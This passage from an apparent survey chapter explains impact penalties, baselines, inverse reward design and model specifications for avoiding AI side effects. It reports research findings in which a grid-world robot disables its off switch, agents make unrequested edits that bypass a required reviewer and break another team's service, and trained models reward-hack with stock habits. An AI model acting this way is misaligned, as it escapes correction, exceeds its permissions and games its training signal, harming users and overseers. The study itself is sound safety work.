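where the *baseline* is the state of affairs against which the penalty measures change, such as what would have happened had the system done nothing.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples to explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban. Walking through a vase saves a robot only a little time, so even a moderate penalty makes it go round. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid both.

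The simplest way to measure distance is to ask whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. After breaking one vase it can't, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *relative reachability*, which looks at every state the robot could have reached from the baseline and measures how much harder each one has become to reach:

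penalty = average over all states of (reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state), counting losses only

Reachability is 1 for the robot's current state, falls with each step needed to reach another state, and is 0 for a state the robot can never reach. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so each one adds to the penalty. In one test, a robot had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, was quicker than pushing it aside. The robot pushed the box aside when the penalty used relative reachability, but pushed it into the corner when the penalty used the simpler measure.

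### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the system could still do at other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the system a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, the system estimates Qᵢ(action), the most it could score on that goal from now on if it took the action first. It compares this with Qᵢ(nothing), the most it could score if it first did nothing for one step. Then

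penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

scale = Q₁(nothing) + Q₂(nothing) + …

reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The number λ sets how heavily to penalise impact. Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the arbitrary

units used to score the auxiliary goals. Without this division, scoring them out of 1,000 instead of 100 would make the penalty ten times larger. Turner and colleagues let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

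Suppose the car's auxiliary goals are delivering parcels and towing a trailer. If it stays parked, it could later score 60 on parcels and 40 on towing, so the scale is 100. The table treats each plan from the running example as a single action. The task costs include time and injuries but not damage, because the designer forgot it.

| Plan | Parcels afterwards | Towing afterwards | Penalty ÷ scale | Total, λ = $0 | Total, λ = $10 | Total, λ = $100 | Total, λ = $1,000 |
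|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 39 | 0.02 | $13.50 | $13.70 | **$15.50** | $33.50 |
| B | 58 | 39 | 0.03 | $12.60 | **$12.90** | $15.60 | $42.60 |
| C | 45 | 15 | 0.40 | **$11.80** | $15.80 | $51.80 | $411.80 |

Once λ exceeds about $2.16, the car stops driving over kerbs, although the objective has no term for kerbs or suspension. A car with a bent suspension is worse at almost any job, so nearly any auxiliary goal would have protected the suspension. If λ is too high, the car stays parked. For a trip that the passenger values at $30, this happens once λ exceeds $825.

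### What the change is measured against

The obvious baseline is the system's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a dish of sushi travelling along a restaurant's conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the restaurant can never return to its starting state, so a robot penalised for departing from this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

A baseline of inaction avoids that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a change, and the robot is penalised for it at every step. Its best plan may be to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues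 a vase from the rubbish and then, for the same reason, throws it away.

A *stepwise* baseline fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot receives a penalty once for the rescue, and none afterwards for leaving the vase alone. Because a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later, the system also has to predict what would follow from the action and from inaction, and compare the two forecasts.

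Sometimes, though, people want an effect undone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The paper recommends a baseline that runs from the start of the task, which gives the robot a reason to close the door, but the same baseline also leads robots to put rescued vases back on the belt.

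They propose to prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to protect the rescued vase may also be large enough to make the robot ignore other side effects of finishing the task. It would also give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would keep receiving the reward while it ran. They consider the problem unsolved. A good baseline would let the robot undo the steps it took, such as opening the door, but not the result it was sent to achieve, and the system would need a causal model of its task to distinguish the two.

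The problem is more basic for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so a car with a stepwise baseline isn't penalised for spilling it. Staying parked is a sensible baseline for choosing a route before setting off, but steering needs a different one. Lindner and colleagues say that someone would have to design a safe default for tasks like driving, which takes expert knowledge and isn't always possible.

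### Five small worlds in 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In four of them, the robot had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off switch or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase and not put it back.

The experiments used a default λ of 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A version of AUP that planned ahead with a perfect model of the world got the best outcome in all five test worlds. An ordinary learner with no penalty wedged the crate, bumped into the person and disabled the off switch. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed only in the world with the off switch. In the crate world, the side effect returned when λ was small, and five random goals were enough to prevent it. That number matters because,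 if the goals were unrelated to one another, a designer would expect to need an enormous number before one happened to protect the crate.

No agent reached the goal when λ was above 1, because doing so would have earned a negative reward. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the robot could score nothing on any auxiliary goal. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the robot's reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ. If the goal had been worth 50 points, the limit on λ would have been 50. The value of 0.67 is therefore specific to these worlds and gives no guidance on how heavily to penalise a taxi's impact.

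The off switch also shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that is about to shut down, and AUP penalises that gain. Relative reachability penalises only losses, and the robot that used it disabled the switch.

### Larger tests

Each of those worlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking near it. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

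*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells. The reward ignored green cells, and any changes the agent caused to them counted as side effects. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration.

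| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These are real reductions, and the designers didn't have to tell the agent anything about green cells. But no designer would accept a taxi that still does three quarters of the damage. Turner and colleagues also measured all these results in the same environments they had used for training. A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in two of the static tasks, but the agent earned somewhat less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, this agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

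Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what happened in the grid worlds, and the researchers could not explain why. That makes it hard to predict how the method would behave in a new environment.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says impact measures remain limited to relatively simple environments because they require the system to observe the state of the world, which it can't do fully in an open-ended environment. For agents built from language models, researchers have mostly studied side effects by testing the agents with simulated tools, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Others have built guards that sit outside the model. One of these keeps the idea of reversibility but applies it to one action at a time, blocking actions that are hard to reverse.

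### The price of impact

An impact penalty replaces a long list of separate penalties with a single weight, λ, but the designer still has to set it. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be, which is a useful interpretation but doesn't supply a number. The value also depends on the units of the task. If the designer rewrites the car's costs in cents instead of dollars, λ has to be 100 times larger to produce the same behaviour.

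In the example above, any λ between $2.16 and $825 gave a sensible trip. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, especially in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Suppose a cruder measure also counts the changes that any trip makes to the surrounding traffic, adding 0.5 to the impact of every plan, and the passenger values the trip at only $14. The car now takes plan B only if λ is between $2.16 and about $2.64. A designer who started at $10 and lowered λ a dollar at a time would find the car still parked at $3 and driving over kerbs at $2.

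More capable systems can make this worse. A car that could predict how its trip would alter every later traffic jam would predict a large impact from every action. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single forecasts, so that random disturbances average out, but they knew of nobody who had implemented this. They don't recommend limiting the car's predictions, because it needs them to avoid real harm.

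Krakovna and colleagues (2020) choose the highest weight that still lets the system finish its task. For the $30 trip, that gives a λ just under $825 and the gentle plan A. The rule is easy to follow, but it assumes that the task is worth finishing no matter what it disturbs. It must also be reapplied for each task, since the weight that just permits a $30 trip would rule out a $29 one. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead have the designer choose a rate of bad outcomes, then adjust λ during use until that rate is met.

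### Charging for good changes

No value of λ can correct a penalty that treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a little toxic waste. The system prefers the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. Raising λ strengthens this preference until the plant shuts down. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it discovered a free way to do so.

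AUP has a version of this problem because it penalises gains in ability. Suppose plan B passes a free charging point, and a full battery would leave the car able to score 70 on parcels and 50 on towing. If the car charged its battery, the penalty ÷ scale would rise from 0.03 to 0.20. At a λ of $100, the penalty would be $20, so the car would drive past. Penalising only losses would fix this, but the robot in the off-switch world would again have no reason to leave its switch alone.

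The designer can instead give some auxiliary goals more weight than others, or choose goals that reflect what people value. For the chemical plant, this would mean including a goal that depends on clean water and none that depends on the amount of oxygen. Lindner and colleagues point out that such value functions are easy to get wrong. The designer must again list what matters and decide how much weight it gets, although a rough list may now be enough because each goal covers many side effects.

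### Treating the objective as evidence

Turner's dissertation describes side effects as a game in which the system acts first and learns the true objective later. The system's best strategy is to do well on average over the objectives it might turn out to have. That average depends on which objectives are plausible, and the objective the designer wrote is good evidence about that.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot called Rob to travel across lawns and dirt paths. Alice's objective rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. It includes no penalty for lava, because there was none where she expected Rob to work. If Rob is an ordinary optimiser and later encounters lava, it treats the missing penalty as zero, or as whatever its software outputs for an unfamiliar surface, and may drive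 straight in.

Inverse reward design makes Rob ask what Alice could have wanted, given that she wrote this objective for that terrain. It assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the places they have in mind:

probability of writing an objective ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

The number β measures how good the designer is at this. Rob starts with a range of possible true objectives and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. An objective that rewarded driving on grass would fit badly with what Alice wrote, so its probability falls. But an objective with a huge penalty for lava and one with none would have led to identical behaviour on lava-free terrain, so Alice's objective leaves Rob as uncertain about lava as he was before.

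Uncertainty alone does not make a system cautious. Suppose the designer tested a car on tarmac and gravel, and it comes to a flooded street that would save five minutes, worth $2. The car considers −$5, $0 and +$5 equally likely values for driving through water. These average to zero, so a car that maximises its expected score drives through to gain $2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan that does best in its worst case. Under that rule the car goes round, because driving through could leave it $3 worse off.

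This rule needs a reference point, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline. The car's choice of the detour depended on counting the detour as zero. If driving through the flood counted as zero instead, the detour would be worth −$7, −$2 or $3, and the car would drive through the flood to avoid the possible −$7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the robot's usual behaviour in the training environment. They think this worked because the new maps still allowed similar routes, and they expect the right reference point to vary from case to case.

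In the main experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. Robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, while robots that took the objective literally often drove into it. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the known types. The literal robots did worse because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design had to reason from behaviour planned on the sorted map instead of on the raw measurements, which made it harder to infer what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

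The method also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The method also depends on the range of objectives it considers, because updating can't find what the designer wants if none of them resembles it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise requires a prior over the possible true objectives.

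Krakovna and colleagues raised a more serious limit for the car in their 2018 paper. Inverse reward design doesn't protect against omissions in the environment the designer wrote the objective for, because it assumes the objective is right there. If the test roads had no kerbs, the method will leave the value of kerbs uncertain, and the car will avoid them. But if the roads were full of kerbs and the designer forgot about damage, the method will infer that the designer doesn't mind it.

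### Asking which side effects are acceptable

A system that can identify what it is uncertain about can ask a supervisor. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which a system starts with a list of features it is allowed to change, such as the position of a door. If its plan would change anything else, it asks the supervisor about it, choosing the most informative questions. The supervisor only has to recognise a side effect when the system describes it, not foresee every one. But the system needs a description of the world in terms of features, so it can't ask about anything those features leave out.

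People have limited patience, so the system should ask them about penalties only when the answer matters. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses *minimax regret* to choose the questions. A plan's regret is how much worse it is than the best plan under the true penalties. The system finds the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, then asks about the penalty that contributes most to that regret.

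Suppose the car is uncertain what the penalty for each dollar of damage to itself should be, from zero to one dollar. Plan C is the best of the three plans if the penalty is zero, and plan A is the best if it is one dollar.

| Plan | Regret if damage costs nothing | Regret if damage is priced in full | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.70 | $0 | $1.70 |
| B | $0.80 | $0.10 | **$0.80** |
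| C | $0 | $36.30 | $36.30 |

The car can take plan B without asking, because no answer could save it more than 80 cents. If plans A and B were unavailable and the car had to choose between plan C and not going, the same question could be worth asking.

Lindner and colleagues suggest combining this with an impact penalty. The system would treat a large penalty as a sign that it should ask somebody, instead of subtracting it from the score. The car would ask the passenger about the charging point instead of taking a $20 penalty, and the passenger could say yes. Someone would still have to decide how large a penalty justifies an interruption.

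Systems don't necessarily learn to ask on their own, either. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions of a language-model agent learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear. The paper presents this as support for earlier findings that agents need training examples of asking.

### Holding everything else fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems explain why optimisers push down attributes that the objective leaves out, also worked out when an incomplete objective can do good. They keep the condition that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. They also assume that utility and the resource constraint are smooth, and that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and takes at least as many resources to produce.

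Their simplest remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute missing from its objective. By Proposition 2, if the objective scores the listed attributes correctly when the others stay at their starting levels, every gain in the robot's score is an equal gain for people. The proof takes one line, because nothing that could make the two gains differ can change.

In the recommender example, where the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, suppose each attribute starts at 2. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 2, the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement to 6.78 each, for a true total of 17.6. Without that restriction, the true total would be 14.1. But if the system starts with 1 point each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, it has no spare resources, so it can't improve anything while diversity and well-being are fixed. The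 total stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

A car can't leave everything else unchanged, because driving wears its tyres. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact penalties are an attempt to do this approximately.

### Revising the objective often enough

The other remedy is for a person to inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. However short the interval, the robot could raise its score by slightly increasing a listed attribute while lowering an unlisted one by any amount. By Proposition 3, the choice with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which yields a gain of zero.

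*SafeAgent* (2025), which tests language-model agents, notes that an agent that answers every request by announcing it has finished would be 100% safe and completely useless. A designer who insists on a guarantee against every possible robot will likewise get a safe but useless system.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never wastes resources. It may lower diversity to gain revenue, but it won't lower diversity without gaining anything. More exactly, it never moves to a state if an alternative scores at least as high, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less.

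Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing such a robot's objective. The designer can list only a limited number of attributes, and should choose those with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of budget. If these are all strictly more sensitive than the rest, any increase in the robot's score also increases utility, as long as the robot stays close enough to where it started. Resources can then move only from attributes that currently matter less to those that matter more.

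In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × its amount). When revenue and engagement have 1 point each, their sensitivities are 0.5. The other two attributes have 7 points each, so their sensitivities are about 0.07. The right objective to start with is therefore made of revenue and engagement. When all four attributes have 5 points, their sensitivities are all 0.1. Optimising the same objective beyond that point does harm, so the designers have to replace it or stop optimising.

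Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to a sequence of revisions, but the robot must move slowly enough that it can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next inspection. Improvement continues until the most sensitive attribute left off the list is as sensitive as every attribute on it, which may happen before the world reaches its best state. The robot also must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the objective, though an optimiser may have a reason to interfere.

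Under Proposition 5, combining the two remedies reaches the best state. At each inspection, the person lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The table shows two such steps for the recommender, each run to its end.

| Objective in use | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
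| Revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **20** |

No objective here includes more than two of the four attributes, yet the result is as good as it would be with an objective that included all four. Well-being falls from 7 to 5 along the way, which is correct because the system had too much of it relative to revenue.

To choose each pair, however, the person has to know how sensitive all four attributes are, including the two left out. The guarantee therefore covers attributes that people care about and can judge but can't fit into one objective. It doesn't cover an attribute that nobody has thought of. If the designers had never considered community well-being, they would leave it out of every revision and wouldn't learn that it mattered until users began to complain.

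## Telling the system in words instead of numbers

Almost every method so far requires someone to supply a number, even if only the weight on an impact penalty. Language models may offer a way around this. A passenger can tell one to get across town quickly without wrecking the car, and it will probably reject plan C, because it has learned from human writing that people don't want $37 of damage to save two minutes. It may also avoid blocking an ambulance, even if the passenger didn't mention ambulances. If a system has already learned what people mind, designers might not need to list side effects or assign penalties to them.

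The instruction still doesn't specify whether to choose plan A or plan B. Companies that build language models face the same problem in many different tasks, and some have published long documents on how their models should handle it.

### Ranking, limits and judgement in written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: OpenAI's fixed "root rules", its system messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and default guidelines (OpenAI, 2025). The ranking is strict, so a higher instruction overrides a lower one whatever the user would gain by ignoring it. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That is a sensible default for an assistant that drafts emails, but a self-driving car that did nothing on a winding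 road would crash.

This ranking can't settle many ordinary trade-offs. The passenger asks in one sentence to get there quickly and to spare the car, so the two wishes have equal authority.

Other passages set limits. Some are absolute, such as the ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. Others come from a *scope of autonomy*, an agreement about what the assistant may do without asking again. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI suggests storing such terms in a record with fields for the maximum cost, the deadline and the allowed tools. The assistant must keep to these terms even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.

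The written rules still use numbers, but these are limits, and limits don't guide choices that stay within them. The assistant in the example says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, but it doesn't say how much more it would pay for one. A budget of $4,000 might allow an extra $50 or $900.

The passage on side effects relies on the assistant's judgement to weigh them. The assistant should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and in proportion to the task. It should prefer steps it can undo itself over steps the user would have to undo. For instance, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted, it offers to archive them instead. If the right balance between side effects, cost, speed and quality is unclear, the assistant should ask the user where practical, and otherwise make assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible case. Choosing assumptions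 this way is close to the minimax regret rule in the previous section, but without any figures for regret.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls this kind of guidance a decision rubric. The model should balance the considerations against other objectives, such as finishing the task quickly. The phrase "in proportion" gives no numerical trade-off, so two careful readers could apply the rubric to plans A and B and choose differently.

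OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a guide to good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, built around five values that include minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences.

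The update also let users explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the changelog entry that moved this rule from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Letting users override the rule makes sense for damage to a passenger's own car, but protection for cyclists has to come from the remaining root rules. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's account of the purpose of those rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

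Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It too contains a strict ranking, in which human control comes before capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft also bans certain actions. Those bans are limits. Neither plan A nor plan B threatens anyone's control of the car, so putting human control first doesn't determine which to choose either.

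### What a more capable model could work out

In its March explanation, OpenAI considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model could infer all this from an instruction like "be helpful and safe". It accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective answers, such as mathematics, but replies that in ethics and values "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Such a short rule would also give people outside the company nothing specific to dispute.

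The reply holds for plans A and B, where reasonable people disagree and a more capable model can't find the answer through more reasoning. It is weaker for plan C, which almost everyone would reject.

A capable model could also use facts that a fixed penalty per minute leaves out. For example, a model with access to the passenger's calendar could check whether there was a flight to catch. This advantage doesn't depend on the model having better values than the designer. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 update has a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

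Developers can also convey trade-offs through examples. OpenAI says the examples in its Model Spec are often hard requests near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several reasons already point to the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

In the running example, suppose the designer gives the model a single case, in which the car rejects plan C in favour of plan B. Any price above about 2.2 cents per dollar of damage fits that choice, so the case rules out ignoring damage and little else. To narrow the range of prices, the designer needs cases in which the two plans are nearly tied, and people will argue about those.

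### Where the numbers went

A car that takes spoken instructions may still need a number to act on them. If the language model passes the request to a route planner such as GraphHopper, the model has to set how many seconds an extra kilometre must save. The passenger never sees that figure, and the model may choose a different one the next time it gets the same request.

Even when a specification describes the desired behaviour in words, the developer still has to train the model to produce it, and training involves numbers. In reinforcement learning, the score for each attempt may come from a program that checks the result, another model acting as a grader, or a *reward model*, which learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If an attempt finishes the task but also deletes something the user wanted, the score reflects how much the deletion counts against finishing the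 task, even if nobody chose that weighting.

The mix of training tasks also affects the rate. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 1 point if a grader finds an unwanted deletion. Acting without asking lets it finish an extra 5% of all tasks but causes an unwanted deletion in 20% of them. If every task is checked for deletions, acting without asking gains 0.05 points per task and loses 0.20. If only one task in ten is checked, the average loss falls to 0.02, and training favours acting without asking. The effective penalty for a deletion is then a tenth of the reward for finishing a task, although that figure does not appear in any grader or document.

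OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug. Its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Four models with the same instructions

An experiment with teams of agents gives some idea of how much behaviour can vary under the same written rules. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) placed two copies of a language model, here called Alice and Bob, in a shared code repository. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns, and the rules require her to send the request through a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable. Bob can still edit the file directly, which the researchers call a favour.

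Nobody tells Bob to help, and Bob earns nothing by helping. In the trap tasks, the obvious change also breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, although a safe change would meet Alice's need just as well. The table gives results for 50 runs of each model in each condition. The warm-up tasks were either all safe or all traps.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, safe warm-up | Harmful favours, safe warm-up | Harmful favours, trap warm-up |
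|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29% | 0% | 1% |

The harmful share covers only favours on trap tasks. It ranges from zero to three quarters, so the difference must come from the models, not the instructions. For three of the models, the harmful share fell by 18 to 33 percentage points when the two warm-up tasks were traps.

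These percentages are not quite exchange rates, because agents didn't know by default that a change would harm the absent team. They partly measure how carefully each model checked before editing. But checking also takes effort, and nobody had specified how much of it the agents should do.

Choudhury and colleagues came closer to measuring a rate by limiting GPT-6-Luna's turns per task. The owner of the file did a favour on 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with 8, and none with 4, although owners with 4 turns still passed 98% of the tests on their own work. The model was trading help against its own remaining turns at a rate that no instruction specified. With 4 turns, adding an instruction to help where possible raised favours from zero to 87%. Wording can clearly have a strong effect on behaviour, but a rate that changes this much with one added instruction is hard to rely on.

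### A rule, a penalty and a warning

The same experiments compared several ways of preventing the harm, all with GPT-6-Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped Alice from asking Bob directly, but Bob could still see her messages to the reviewer and often made the change unasked. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to 61%, and the harmful share stayed at about 44%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended all favours. This limit, written in words, prevented the harm, but it also ruled out the safe favours and left Alice's blocked tasks unfinished.

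Choudhury and colleagues then tried a penalty for favours that harmed the absent team. The penalty presumably worked through the scores that agents saw after each task, since the paper describes no retraining. They also tried automatic warnings without a penalty. If something had broken, a basic warning listed the files edited in the last round, and a more precise one identified the edit responsible. Each condition had 20 runs of 10 trap tasks, so the published percentages convert to counts out of 200.

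| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Tasks Alice's side completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 141 |
| Basic warning | 165 | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Precise warning | 174 | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty cut the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. The number of harmful favours halved and the number of safe ones rose by 20, so the agents often found a safer way to help instead of refusing. The penalty prevented 34 breakages but left 14 more tasks unfinished. That is a good trade if a breakage is at least 0.41 times as bad as an unfinished task, which somebody has to decide.

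The precise warning prevented almost as many breakages as the penalty, and agents given it completed 12 more tasks than agents with no intervention. With only 20 runs of one model, the gap between 34 and 36 harmful favours is too small to interpret. But the warnings carried no penalty, so these agents seem to have avoided harm largely because they found out about it. That supports letting the model weigh harms itself, at least those that nearly everyone would want to avoid. Both methods still needed tests that could detect the damage, so agents would have received neither a penalty nor a warning for a side effect nobody had thought to test for.

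### Penalties with nothing to earn

A car that loses points for causing harm but gains none for arriving will stay parked. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found the same failure when they trained language models. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail, so each earns 0 for the outcome, and one also loses 1 point for using a forbidden command. The average is −0.25, so the attempt with the forbidden command is 0.75 below average and the other three are 0.25 above it, even if they did nothing. Training makes above-average behaviour more likely, so the model can learn to stop trying.

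To test this, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs for a program that checks every step. One version lost points for each invalid step and got no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs. Versions trained only on rewards kept working in every run. Adding credit for progress to the penalty prevented this failure in one of three runs.

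The penalty worked when the model also had a reward for the outcome. In a test with real shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone committed 3.71 violations per episode, such as deleting directories. Adding penalties, with credit for the compliant alternative, reduced this to 0.66. Success rates were 12% and 10%, a difference within the noise, and both were too low to show whether being careful would make a capable agent less successful.

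Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. In simulated airline customer service, they found that penalising breaches of generic rules, such as confirming before acting, led the agent to avoid the risky actions altogether. Rules closer to the task, such as looking up a booking before changing it, prevented this but did no better on average than training on outcomes alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and a rule that captured that would have been the task description. This strongly supports using words, because a customer can say in one sentence which change they want, and no list of checkable violations can express that.

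### Penalties written during training

Language models can also write the penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model as a counsellor and another as a story writer. With a reward model alone, the counsellor began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", a side effect no designer would have listed in advance.

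In the researchers' method, a second model reads 32 responses every five training steps, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty. The method drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any longer. A third model checks every response, and the score becomes

score = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits in the response

After 200 steps, the counsellor scored 3.80 on an outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 for the version without penalties. The story writer scored 60.5, compared with 54.8. The reward model, however, gave higher scores to the versions without penalties. The same model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the new method, but a different grader also scored the penalised version higher, at 4.06 compared with 3.54.

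The formula deducts 0.5 for each penalised habit. These reward models use the same equation as the passenger-choice model described earlier, so a gap of 0.5 means people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, of the time. A response with one penalised habit therefore ties with a clean one if the predicted preference for it, before the penalty, is 62%. The deduction is the same for every habit, so opening with "Okay" is penalised as much as a fault in the content.

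This resembles revising an incomplete objective often enough, with a language model as the inspector, and it has the same limitation, because the inspector can only penalise a habit that has already appeared. Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the known habits, and the counsellor developed mostly different ones. Catching a habit late is tolerable when the habit is "galactic", but an agent with access to a company's files may do serious damage the first time it shows a bad habit.

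### How often agents do damage nobody asked for

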